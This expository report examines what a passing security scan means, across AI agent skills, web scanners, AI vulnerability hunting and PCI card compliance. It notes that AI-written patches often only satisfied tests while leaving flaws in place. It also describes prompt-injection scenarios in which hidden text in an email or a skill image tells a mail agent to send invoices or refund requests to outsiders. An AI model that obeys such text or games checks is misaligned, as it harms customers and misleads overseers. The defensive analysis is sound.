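# Limits of automated security scanning as assurance for AI agents

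## What a security scan does and what a pass can mean

An automated security scanner is a program that examines a computer system and reports weaknesses an attacker could use. Companies scan their websites, their networks and the software they buy, and more recently AI agents and the add-ons that agents load. A scan that finds nothing serious counts as a pass. People use passes to decide whether to publish an add-on in a marketplace or approve an installation. Whether a pass justifies the decision depends partly on the scanner and partly on assumptions that do not appear in the scan result.

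### An agent that answers the mail

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A company might have an agent read each message in its shared mailbox, look up the customer's order and send a reply that no employee checks first. Other agents have much wider powers. The malware-checking service VirusTotal (2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, as able to execute shell commands, work on files and make network requests. Unless the owner confines OpenClaw, an attacker who takes control of it can reach nearly the whole machine.

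The company can teach its agent new tasks by adding skills. In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. At start-up the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads and follows the full instructions, running the scripts where needed. A refund skill for the mail agent might explain when a customer qualifies and include a short script that calculates the amount.

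The tools usually come from a tool server, a program that offers actions such as "search the mailbox" or "send a reply". Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic, an MCP server runs on the user's device or on the internet and can supply data and ready-made prompts as well as actions.

Nearly everything in this arrangement is text that the model reads, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, text placed in what an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. A stranger could write to the mailbox to complain about a late delivery and add, in white letters on a white background, an order to forward the last fifty invoices to an outside address. The model receives the company's instructions and the stranger's message as the same kind of input, and it may obey both. Hostile text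 can also appear in a skill or a tool's description.

### Flaws, findings and passes

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness an attacker could use. The definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in code. If the company lets its agent send any attachment to any address without approval, that is a flaw, even if the software works as its programmers intended.

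A finding is a scanner's report of one suspected flaw, usually with a location and a severity. In a sample report from NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, a scanner for agent skills, one finding flags line 23 of a script with 94% confidence. That line collects environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. A finding remains a suspicion until someone checks it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a scanner's alarm a "positive" rather than a "detection".

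A pass means that the scan found nothing serious enough to fail under the scanner's rules, but the report may still list issues. SkillSpector adds 50 points for each critical issue, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, and it labels any total up to 20 "SAFE". Sending data to an external web address is a medium issue, and so is a trigger broad enough for common words to activate the skill. A refund skill with both issues and no scripts would score exactly 20 and be labeled "SAFE".

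Other scanners use different criteria for a pass. ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, gives a "Pass" when its audit finds no visible issue above low risk. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the public summary leaves out low-confidence findings. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* lets users choose a strict, balanced or permissive policy, or write their own, so the same skill can fail at one company and pass at another.

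### Looking from outside and looking inside

Scanners get their evidence in two main ways. A black-box scan sends inputs to a system and examines the responses, without access to the source code or internal records. On the company's web login page, for example, it would submit malformed passwords and look for responses that reveal a known weakness. It needs no cooperation from the software's author, and any behavior it triggers has actually occurred in the running system. But it can find only the flaws that its inputs trigger.

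Code inspection examines a program's files. The simplest form matches text against known suspicious patterns. A more elaborate form traces data through a program, for instance from a stored password to a command that sends it over the network. Some scanners also use a language model to compare a skill's description with what its code appears to do. Inspection can examine a line that would run only once a year, which a black-box scan would almost certainly miss, but it does not observe the system running. NVIDIA lists among SkillSpector's limits that it executes nothing, cannot read text in images or analyse compiled or encrypted code, and may miss patterns in languages other than English.

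### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a scanner sorts what it examines. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of the flaws or malicious items present that the scanner reports. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Take an invented batch of 100 skills, 10 malicious and 90 harmless:

| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it | Total |
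|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless skill | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The scan flags 8 of the 10 malicious skills, a detection rate of 80%, and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 10%. The company wants to know how likely a skill that passed is to be malicious, which neither rate measures. In the column of passes, 2 of the 83 skills are malicious, or about 2.4%.

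That last figure depends on the base rate, the share of all scanned items that are malicious. Suppose 50 of the 100 skills were malicious and the scanner's error rates stayed the same. It would flag 40 of the malicious skills and miss 10, and it would pass 45 of the 50 harmless ones. Of its 55 passes, 10 would be malicious, or 18%.

The scanner's output alone isn't enough to fill in the table. It gives only the bottom row, 17 flags and 83 passes, and splitting those totals requires an independent way of knowing which skills are malicious. Lowering the false positive rate can also lower the detection rate. A scanner that passes everything has a false positive rate of zero but detects nothing. Cisco's scanner can run its language-model check several times and keep only the findings that a majority of runs agree on, which cuts false alarms but would also discard a real flaw found in only one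 of three runs.

### The agent's components and the agent's behaviour

Agent scanners examine either the components the agent loads or the agent's behaviour. The components here are the refund skill, its script, and the mail server's tool descriptions. To examine behaviour, a scanner sends the agent test messages and records what it does.

A component scan can run before installation, and a marketplace can run one on every skill it lists. The scan cannot detect anything outside the components, such as the stranger's white-on-white message, which does not exist until the stranger sends it. A behavioural probe could put a message like this in the mailbox and check whether the agent sends out the invoices. But the probe covers only the messages the testers thought of and the agent as it was that day, and a language model may respond differently to the same message another time.

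Koc and colleagues divide the risk of skills into three layers: the skill's own files, the tools and servers it expects to use, and what the agent does when it runs. The three kinds of scanner they examined worked mainly on the files, though one also covered some tool use. None fully observed the agent at run time. Even if every component of the mail agent passes, the scans therefore don't establish what the agent will do with its next message.

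### Testing, compliance, certification and assurance

People often use these four words interchangeably. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Running a scanner on the refund skill is testing in this sense. It produces a score but doesn't determine whether that score is good enough.

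ISO does not define "compliance" in that vocabulary, but in practice the word means meeting a standard's written requirements under the standard's own procedure. If company policy requires a SkillSpector score of 20 or less, the mail agent complies when every one of its skills scores 20 or less, whether or not 20 is a sensible limit.

ISO defines certification as third-party attestation, a formal statement that an object fulfils specified requirements, issued by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object. A publisher who scans its own skill and posts the result has made only a declaration, even if it hires a consultant to run the scan under its control. A certificate covers only the objects or characteristics in its scope, so one for the refund skill does not cover the mail server.

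Assurance is different in kind because it concerns a claim about the system. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved, and such a claim has limits, conditions and a duration. For the mail agent, the claim might be that for the next six months, with these three skills and this mail server, the agent will send each customer's records only to that customer. A scan report can be part of the evidence for that claim, but someone still has to explain how the evidence supports it.

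### Five claims a reader may take from a pass

A manager who sees "Pass" beside the refund skill could take it to mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. These checks ran and reported nothing.
2. No flaw of the listed kinds is present.
3. No serious flaw is present.
4. The system will not suffer a breach.
5. The agent will act safely.

Scanner makers and marketplaces stay close to the top of this list in their explanations. Cisco's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe, only that the scanner detected no known threat patterns. OpenClaw tells ClawHub users the same. But the labels, which a manager is more likely to see than the explanations, imply more. SkillSpector prints "SAFE", and Cisco's sample code tests a value named "is_safe".

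Even the claim that a scan's checks found nothing can overstate what a pass means. The scan may have found problems below the reporting threshold, and it may have run fewer checks than a manager supposes. SkillSpector's language-model stage is optional, and without a network connection the scanner looks up known vulnerable software in a small built-in list instead of the full database. ClawHub labels unfinished and failed audits separately, since a scan that never ran also produces no findings.

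Going further down the list requires an argument, which can be tested using definitions from ISO's assurance vocabulary. An argument is valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound only if the premises are also true. Getting from a scan that reports no problems to the conclusion that the agent is safe takes four steps, each with its own premise. If the manager were 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If one premise failed, the agent might still act safely, but the manager could no longer conclude that from the scan.

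To conclude that a skill has no flaw of the listed kinds, the manager has to assume that the checks would have reported any such flaw and that the skill would then have failed. This detection premise fails if a listed flaw is somewhere the scanner cannot read. SkillSpector's list includes hidden instructions, but if the refund skill came with a picture of a form, the scanner could not read a line in the picture telling the agent to copy every refund request to an outside address. The premise also fails for the refund skill that scored 20, because the scanner reported its two medium issues and still passed it.

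Concluding from a pass that an agent has no serious flaws requires the coverage premise that every serious flaw would be of a listed kind and in a part the scanner examined. This premise could easily be false for the mail agent. The refund skill might have no flaws while the mail server accepts commands from anyone on the office network. The weakness might also be in a procedure, and no line of code may look suspicious. For example, the agent might disclose order details to anyone who quotes an order number, when order numbers run in sequence and so are easy to guess.

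A prediction that there will be no breach assumes that any successful attack would need a serious flaw that already existed at the time of the scan. But an attacker who phones an employee and persuades them to reveal the mailbox password needs no such flaw, and several minor weaknesses may together give an attacker a way in. The system also changes after the scan. OpenClaw, for example, has ClawHub's active skills scanned again every day in case a clean one becomes malicious.

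The last step, concluding that the agent acts safely, assumes that the agent does harm only when someone has breached the system (the conduct premise). This is often close enough to the truth for ordinary software, but an agent can do damage with nobody attacking it, for instance by confusing two customers called Anna Weber and sending one the other's invoice. ClawHub's separate risk rating relates to this exposure, because it measures how much power a skill has when people use it as intended. If the company counts only break-ins as breaches, prompt injection can also cause harm without a breach, because the stranger's message arrives by the ordinary route and the agent forwards the invoices with permissions the company gave it.

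## Detection rate: how many flaws web scanners find

A scanner's detection rate determines how far a pass can rule out the listed flaws. Researchers can calculate that rate only on a system whose flaws they already know, so to test web scanners they have often built a website with deliberate flaws and scanned it.

### How a scanner loses a flaw

*Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) divides a black-box web scanner into three modules. The crawler starts from a web address, follows links and lists every place where the site accepts input, such as a search box or an upload button. At each of these places, the attack module submits values that are likely to trigger a particular flaw. The analysis module checks the returned pages for signs that an attack worked.

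Scanners commonly look for cross-site scripting, a flaw in which a website passes an attacker's script to a visitor's browser as if the script were part of the site. To find this flaw in a search page, a scanner has to locate the search box, submit a fragment of script as the search term, and check whether the results page contains the fragment unaltered. SQL injection affects the database. If a login form inserts the username directly into a database command, a visitor can type extra commands into the username field. To test for this, a scanner may submit a stray quotation mark and look for a database error. If the page hides its errors, the scanner can inject a command that tells the database to wait twenty seconds, then measure how long the page takes to respond.

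A flaw reaches the report only if all three stages succeed:

detection rate = P(reach the flaw) × P(trigger it, once reached) × P(recognize it, once triggered)

A scanner that managed each stage 80% of the time would report 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the flaws.

Doupé and colleagues found that scanners missed flaws at every stage of a scan. They tested the scanners on WackoPicko, a working website they had built with sixteen flaws, where people share photos and buy high-quality copies. Burp and N-Stalker did not recognize the multi-line text box in the site's guestbook as an input, so on their own they never tested it. Another scanner, w3af, found both guestbook fields but left one blank while it attacked the other, and the site rejected every entry because it required both. NTOSpider logged in to the administrators' area with the username "admin" and the password "admin" but did not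 report the weak password, apparently because its analysis module did not register that the login had worked.

### Detection rates on test sites

Bau, Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *State of the Art*, ran eight commercial scanners, all approved for payment-card compliance, against a purpose-built site with about 90 confirmed flaws. The average detection rate depended heavily on the class of flaw:

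| Class of flaw | Average detection rate of the eight scanners |
|---|---|
| Simple reflected cross-site scripting | 62.5% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Second-order SQL injection | 0% |
| Every other class | 32.5% or less |

A reflected script appears in the site's immediate response, where a scanner looks first. A site saves a stored script and displays it later, perhaps on another page, so the scanner has to return to the right place to find it. Second-order SQL injection is even harder to detect. On WackoPicko, a visitor could register with a database command as a first name, and the command took effect only when the visitor opened a page listing users with similar names. The literature review in *Evaluation of Black-Box Web Application Security Scanners in Detecting Injection Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes a 2011 experiment in which three scanners also did poorly on stored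 SQL injection, even after the testers had taught them the attack.

Bau and colleagues nevertheless thought the results showed the promise of automated tools as a group, and they pointed out that the scanners tested most heavily for the classes of flaw most common in practice. An average over classes can therefore understate what a scanner catches on an ordinary site. The same eight scanners also examined old versions of three widely used programs, Drupal, phpBB and WordPress. According to the 2022 review, they did very well on information leaks and session management and found about half of the scripting and SQL injection flaws.

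This detection rate is a good reason to run a scanner, because a company that fixes half of its injection flaws is better off than one that fixes none. It gives a manager much less reason to rely on a scan with no findings, because even on the easier targets the scanner missed about half of the flaws in two of the most important classes.

In the same year, security consultant Larry Suto ran seven scanners on public demonstration sites that scanner vendors had set up, which should have been an easier test. According to Dark Reading's *Test*, the tools missed nearly half of the flaws even after Suto had tuned them. NTOSpider found the most, at 94%, while Hailstorm found 62% and WebInspect 33%. Qualys's service, which allowed no tuning, found 28.5%. Jeremiah Grossman, the founder of a rival security company, blamed the crawlers, saying that when a scanner misses a flaw, it has almost always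 failed to find the link leading to it.

The two 2010 tests with named products ranked the scanners differently. NTOSpider, the clear winner in Suto's test, reported only three of WackoPicko's sixteen flaws, while WebInspect, near the bottom of Suto's list, reported six and tied for the most. The tests used different sites, and may have used different versions and settings. A detection rate describes a scanner on a particular site with a particular set of flaws, so buyers can't assume the same rate on their own sites.

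These numbers also can't be applied to scanners on sale today, because the products tested date from around 2009. Some of the obstacles they faced, such as pages built in Flash, have since gone, but web applications have also become harder to scan. In the 2022 study, five scanners tested on a modern, deliberately insecure shop application missed most of the injection flaws in almost every mode, and some scanners found none.

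### Why more scanners may not help

If one scanner misses half the flaws, a company might reasonably run several and hope that each catches what the others miss. WackoPicko allows a direct test of this. Doupé and colleagues ran eleven scanners, priced from nothing to tens of thousands of dollars, in three settings. In the first, they gave the scanner only the site's home page. In the second, they added a valid login. In the third, a person first clicked through the vulnerable pages, uploaded a picture, bought another and used a coupon, so that the scanner could use the resulting traffic.

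No scanner reported eight of the sixteen flaws in any setting:

| Flaw in WackoPicko | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Administrators' session numbers count upward, so an outsider can guess one | The site issues the number only after an administrator logs in, and the scanners had no such login |
| An administrator's password is "admin" | One scanner logged in but did not report it |
| Changing the user number in a web address opens another person's profile | Eight scanners never changed the number, and none worked out which pages should require a login |
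| A new user's first name can contain a database command | The attack requires an account; five scanners created accounts, but they may never have tried this attack |
| The tag on an uploaded picture can make the site overwrite other files | No scanner could upload a picture unaided, and only two could after a demonstration |
| A photo comment can contain a script, which becomes active after a preview | Most scanners probably stopped when the preview looked safe; one planted a working script and did not report it |
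| Anyone who has the address of a high-quality picture can download it without paying | The scanner would have to know that the picture is for sale |
| A customer can apply one coupon repeatedly until the order is free | The scanner would have to know that a coupon should work once |

Students with average security skills found every flaw except the one that allowed downloads without payment, so most of the flaws the scanners missed were not especially obscure.

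The scanners' misses overlapped far more than chance would predict. Each of the eleven products found between two and six of the sixteen flaws, counting a flaw as found if the scanner reported it in any setting. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given flaw would be the product of their individual miss rates, or about 2%. On average, less than half a flaw would then have escaped every scanner, but eight did.

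The scanners tended to miss the same flaws because they worked in similar ways and ran into the same obstacles. If no crawler can upload a picture, adding another crawler of the same kind leaves the upload form untested. A second scanner does help when it doesn't share a weakness of the first. Burp, for instance, was the only scanner to find a flaw that let visitors run commands on the server. It injected a command that made the server contact itself a hundred times, and detected that the page had slowed down. But the best single scanner found six flaws, and all eleven together found only eight. To get the extra two, a company would also have had to check many false alarms, since the eleven scanners produced 256 of them in the simplest setting alone.

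The test covered only sixteen flaws on one site, and the researchers had deliberately placed some of them behind obstacles to crawling, so it can't establish that scanners as a group miss half of all web flaws. It does show that passing eleven scanners may provide little more assurance than passing one. A manager who counts each pass as new evidence is assuming that the scanners miss flaws independently of one another, which may not be true.

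### Flaws that depend on what the application is for

Better engineering can fix a crawler that fails to upload pictures, but the coupon and unpaid download flaws pose a different problem. When a customer applies a coupon a second time, the site accepts an ordinary request and returns an ordinary page, with no database error, stray script or suspicious delay. The request is an attack only because the shop's owner meant each coupon to work once, and that rule may not appear anywhere on the site.

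Security researchers call this a business-logic flaw. Access-control flaws, which let people see or do things reserved for others, are often of this kind. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Graylog, a program that companies use to manage their system logs. Ordinary Graylog users were supposed to create access tokens, which work much like passwords, only for their own accounts. The program checked whether the user had permission to create tokens, but not whose account the token was for. An ordinary user could look up an administrator's public user number, put it in the request and receive a token with the administrator's powers.

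The reply to this attack looks just like the reply to a legitimate request. To detect the flaw, a scanner would have to track two users, know that one must not obtain tokens for the other, and try exactly that. A general list of attack strings contains none of this. Similarly, if a mail agent discloses order details to anyone who quotes an order number, a tester has to know who is entitled to those details to recognize the disclosure as a flaw.

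Source code helps because it may show which permissions the program checks, though not necessarily which ones the owner wanted. To learn what the owner wanted, a tester needs documentation, a conversation with the developers, or enough general knowledge to guess what a shop or a logging system is supposed to prevent.

### What AI-driven testing has changed

Language models have that kind of general knowledge, and several research groups have built scanners around them. *WebMaze* (2026), a study of ways to mislead such scanners, describes how they interpret a page's content and plan a sequence of actions. For example, a scanner might recognize a login form, submit valid credentials and explore features only registered users can access. Older scanners often failed to complete such sequences.

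Crawling has improved measurably. *SpiderSapien* (Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that uses a language model to fill in forms, and uses other methods to work out which parts of a page a person could click and in what order. In a test on nine open-source applications, it ran at least 46% more of the applications' code than any of six other scanners, and 16% more than all six combined. The six scanners together therefore missed a good deal of reachable code. The new scanner also found scripting flaws in seven of the applications, while the other six together found them in three. Nobody knows how many scripting flaws the nine applications contain, so the comparison doesn't yield a detection rate.

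Yang and colleagues tested six AI agent systems on 132 known business-logic flaws, which other people had recently discovered in real software. They rebuilt each vulnerable application in an isolated environment and removed product names and other details that might help a model recognize the published flaw. The systems made one attempt as a black-box test and one with read-only access to the source code, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. Hidden instruments in each application recorded whether the agent had caused the forbidden effect, such as obtaining a token for someone else's account.

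The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. Across all six systems, the success rate was 11% in black-box tests and 18% with source code. These rates are low, but they are an advance, since no scanner found flaws of this kind on WackoPicko in 2010.

The agents also failed for familiar reasons. In 35% of the failed attempts, the agent did not work out which users should be barred from which actions. Other agents got stuck at earlier or later steps. One tested a shop without ever placing an order, and instead requested made-up order numbers that did not exist. Another concluded that it had broken in, although the page it received contained the message "Unauthorized".

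The six systems again tended to miss the same flaws. Together they made twelve attempts at each flaw, but they missed 69 of the 132 flaws every time. If their success rates had been the same but their misses had been independent, they would have missed only about 19 every time. The agents ran on models from five developers, so buying from several suppliers evidently does not guarantee independent misses.

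More time helped only a little. Yang and colleagues chose ten of the unsolved flaws, raised the limits to an hour and $50 per attempt, and added two newer models. Agents succeeded in 8 of 160 scheduled attempts, solving three of the ten flaws. The model providers' safeguards blocked 21 attempts, including every one by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so this part of the experiment did not measure that model's ability.

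Agents did much better when they could draw on what they remembered about the software. On a selected set of 20 flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41% when the researchers restored the names and versions of the software, and some agents explicitly recalled past flaws in the product. A company that scans an application it wrote itself can't count on this help, because no model will have read about the application's flaws. Published detection rates for well-known software may therefore overstate the rate for private software.

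In other respects the experiment may underrate AI testing. An agent scored only if it found the chosen flaw, and one agent reported four real defects and scored nothing. Most of the systems got one short attempt in each setting, and the comparison did not include Anthropic's Mythos models, which are stronger at security work than Opus 4.8. The 23% is best read as a measurement of particular systems on a hard class of flaw under a small budget.

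AI agents already compare well with people at finding flaws in some live systems. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an agent system, ARTEMIS, and ten professionals searched a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and outperformed nine of the ten professionals, although the AI agents raised more false alarms than people did. These results don't show whether ARTEMIS found most of the network's flaws or a small fraction, because there was no complete list of them.

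### Large counts and unknown totals

The same problem affects much larger searches. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected organizations access to its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. The Mythos Preview model was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing attacks, but Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance in finding flaws was.

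The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Epoch AI thought it more likely that the new model's advantage lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. The model can often build a working attack, which is good evidence that the flaw is real.

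Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers had since patched | 629 |

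Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that were real (6,009 of 6,376). Statisticians often use that term for the detection rate, the share of all flaws in the software that a scanner finds, so the figure is easy to misread. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. If a program contains 1,000 flaws and a scanner reports ten, all of them real, the scanner's true positive rate in Anthropic's sense is 100% and its detection rate is 1%.

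The 94.2% doesn't necessarily apply to the other 31,590 candidates either. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis about a flaw, before anyone has checked it. The firms prioritize severe findings, and they count a finding as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The rate can be very different when maintainers receive unchecked reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

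Curl also illustrates how little a nearly clean scan may reveal about the flaws that remain. Its developers had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview examined the code in the spring. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could find. By November, the maintainers had confirmed six more flaws from Anthropic's reports, though none is serious and some may be in newer code.

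The overlap between two searches can give an estimate of an unknown total. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If two scanners find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. On WackoPicko, the scanners Acunetix and Burp each found six flaws and had four in common, so the estimate would be 6 × 6 / 4, or nine. The true number was sixteen. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. When scanners tend to miss the same flaws, the estimate is too low, and their large overlap makes an incomplete search look nearly complete.

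### The backlog of fixes

Detecting a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 217 findings in Anthropic's public ledger were marked "fixed" in early November, while maintainers had received another 4,866 that were not. According to VulnCheck, the total number of findings rose by 11,813 between September and November, and the number marked fixed rose by 15.

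The figure of 217 makes the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched findings, including those 217. It adds that VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells data on software flaws. By the larger figure, maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they had received. Many reports were recent, and patches take time. The open-source totals also leave out flaws that companies fix in their own products. In an early update on the project, Anthropic wrote that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

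Thousands of reported flaws remain unpatched. Anthropic keeps the name of the affected project and the type of flaw private until a disclosure period ends, to give maintainers time to fix it. A scanner that checks software against public lists of known flaws can't detect one that isn't listed yet, so it may pass a program in which a security firm has already confirmed a serious flaw.

AI could in principle clear the backlog by writing the patches. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in 2026 with two leading models and six serious, complex flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom produced a patch that closed every known route to the flaw without changing how the program otherwise behaved. Often they closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. A scanner that repeated the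 original attack could then find nothing, even though an attacker would still get in by a different route.

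## Compliance: what a passed payment-card scan certifies

Shops that take cards online have to show passing scans from approved vendors, so a pass serves as official proof of security. All eight commercial scanners in Bau and colleagues' 2010 test were approved for payment-card compliance, but none of them found the site's second-order SQL injection. In 2019, researchers planted flaws in their own shop to find out which ones a certified shop could still have.

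### The standard and the three kinds of check

Visa, Mastercard and other card brands formed the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) to write common security rules. Its main rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), applies to every organization that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its twelve principal requirements range from firewalls and encryption to staff policies and physical access.

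The current version of the standard is 4.0.1. According to Clone Systems' *PCI 4.0.1*, the council released it in June 2024, and the last of the new requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025. PCI SSC's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited comments on this version until 20 July 2026.

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) describes three kinds of check that a shop can use to prove its compliance to the bank that receives its card payments. In a self-assessment, the shop answers a questionnaire about its own practices. In an external scan, an approved scanning vendor probes the shop's internet-facing systems. In an on-site audit, a qualified assessor examines configurations and patches and interviews employees.

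Under the rules in 2019, which varied somewhat between card brands, every online shop needed the questionnaire and the quarterly scans. Shops with more than six million card transactions a year also needed an audit, as did some with one to six million. Smaller shops, the great majority, did not need one.

Today a shop's bank or card brand decides which questionnaire the shop completes. PCI SSC's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) lists five merchant questionnaires that include scans, one of which is for shops that leave payment entirely to another company. The council added scans to that questionnaire because attackers were breaching such shops at what it calls alarming rates. An attacker who can alter the shop's page can tamper with the link that sends customers to the payment company.

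In January 2025, the council removed three other requirements for the same shops, according to the revision history in CoolLife's *PCI Attestation*, a copy of the official form. Instead, each shop itself confirms that its site is not susceptible to attacks from scripts.

### What counts as a pass

Vendors score flaws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. According to PCI SSC's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, an external scan generally passes if it finds no flaw scored 4.0 or higher and no automatic failure, such as a default password. A shop needs passing scans at least once every three months. If new flaws keep appearing between a scan and the rescan, the shop can comply without an entirely clean report by submitting several reports that together show it fixed each flaw in time.

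The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) tests a vendor's scanner before approving the vendor and reviews the approval every year. According to PCI SSC's *Approved Scanning Vendors*, approval means only that the vendor has met the council's requirements for this kind of scanning. The council "does not endorse these security solution providers or their business processes or practices".

A passing report is similarly narrow. It is evidence for the scanning requirement, and PCI SSC's *I have had an external vulnerability scan completed by an ASV* warns shops that it does not show that any other requirement is in place. Some vendors also issue certificates of compliance, but the council does not accept these as proof. Its *Are compliance certificates recognized for PCI DSS validation* advises anyone who receives one to ask for the official form.

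Rahaman and colleagues worked out how much of the standard a scan can check. The most comprehensive questionnaire, for shops that process or store card data, had 340 questions. Of these, 271 concerned company policies or the capabilities of the shop's software, and no outsider could verify the answers automatically. A scanner could verify 31 of the other 69, or about 9% of all the questions. For a shop too small to need an audit, the accuracy of the remaining answers depended on the owner's honesty and competence.

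### A test shop with 35 flaws

To test the scans, the researchers built BuggyCart, a working shop based on software that real merchants use. They planted 35 flaws that violated the standard. Six concerned how the shop stored data, which no outside scan could check. Of the remaining 29, which a scanner could test from outside, 26 had to be fixed because they scored at least 4.0 or because the standard required it. The other three included a remote login service open to the internet, which is acceptable if the passwords are strong.

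The researchers ordered scans from six commercial services. Four had the council's approval, and two sold payment-card scans without it. For each service, they:

1. scanned the shop with all 35 flaws in place;
2. fixed only what the service required;
3. scanned the shop again until the service certified it as compliant;
4. counted the flaws that were left.

The paper withholds the vendors' names. Scanner1 and Scanner4 used the same scanning engine, so they share a row:

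| Service | Detected, of 29 | Fixed before certification | Left at certification | Detected but left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner2 (approved) | 21 | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner1 and Scanner4 (approved) | 17 | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner5 (approved) | 16 | 13 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanner6 (not approved) | 16 | 9 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner3 (not approved) | 7 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

The number of fixed flaws includes a few that disappeared when the researchers fixed something else. The paper's totals for remaining flaws leave out a missing firewall in every row except Scanner6's, so the fixed and remaining flaws add up to 28 in most rows.

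Scanner2, the strictest service, still certified a shop with seven flaws that were mandatory to fix. Scanner5 left 13 mandatory flaws, the engine behind Scanner1 and Scanner4 left 16, and the two unapproved services left 17 and 22. These counts exclude the six storage flaws, which every certified shop could keep.

Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner1 cost $2,995 a year and Scanner4 cost $495, but they used the same engine and produced the same results. Scanner5 cost $250 and left three fewer flaws than either. The approved services did somewhat better than the unapproved ones, but Rahaman and colleagues did not draw a general conclusion from so few services.

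Hiring all six services would have added little, because their misses overlapped, as the scanners' misses did on WackoPicko. Every other service also missed the seven flaws that Scanner2 missed. The researchers then tried four general web scanners on these seven flaws. One detected that the shop sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection, and another found one of two SQL injection flaws. All four scanners missed the remaining five flaws.

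These results are for 2019 products under an older version of the standard, and today's scanners may do better. The council still uses the 4.0 threshold and automatic failures.

### Why a certified shop can keep a flaw

A flaw can remain after certification because it is outside the scan's scope, the scanner doesn't detect it, the vendor scores it too low, or someone waives it. BuggyCart has an example of each, and the four causes need different remedies.

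BuggyCart stored the security codes from its customers' cards, which PCI DSS forbids even if the shop encrypts them. An outside scan cannot check what is in the database, so every service certified the shop despite this flaw. The questionnaire includes a question about the codes, but the owner only has to tick a box. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty in the United States for a false answer, although a card brand may fine the shop if a breach follows. A better scanner would not help, because someone has to inspect the database. Rules for AI agents can have the same problem. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on new council guidance for agents that handle card data, but a scan of the shop's web server can't establish whether an employee really reviews what the agent does.

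The administrators' login page was open to SQL injection, a flaw with a score of 9.8. The council's guidelines require vendors to look for SQL injection and to fail any site that has it, but none of the six services reported it. Each scan sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, which the researchers took as a sign that the services had repeatedly tried injection and similar attacks.

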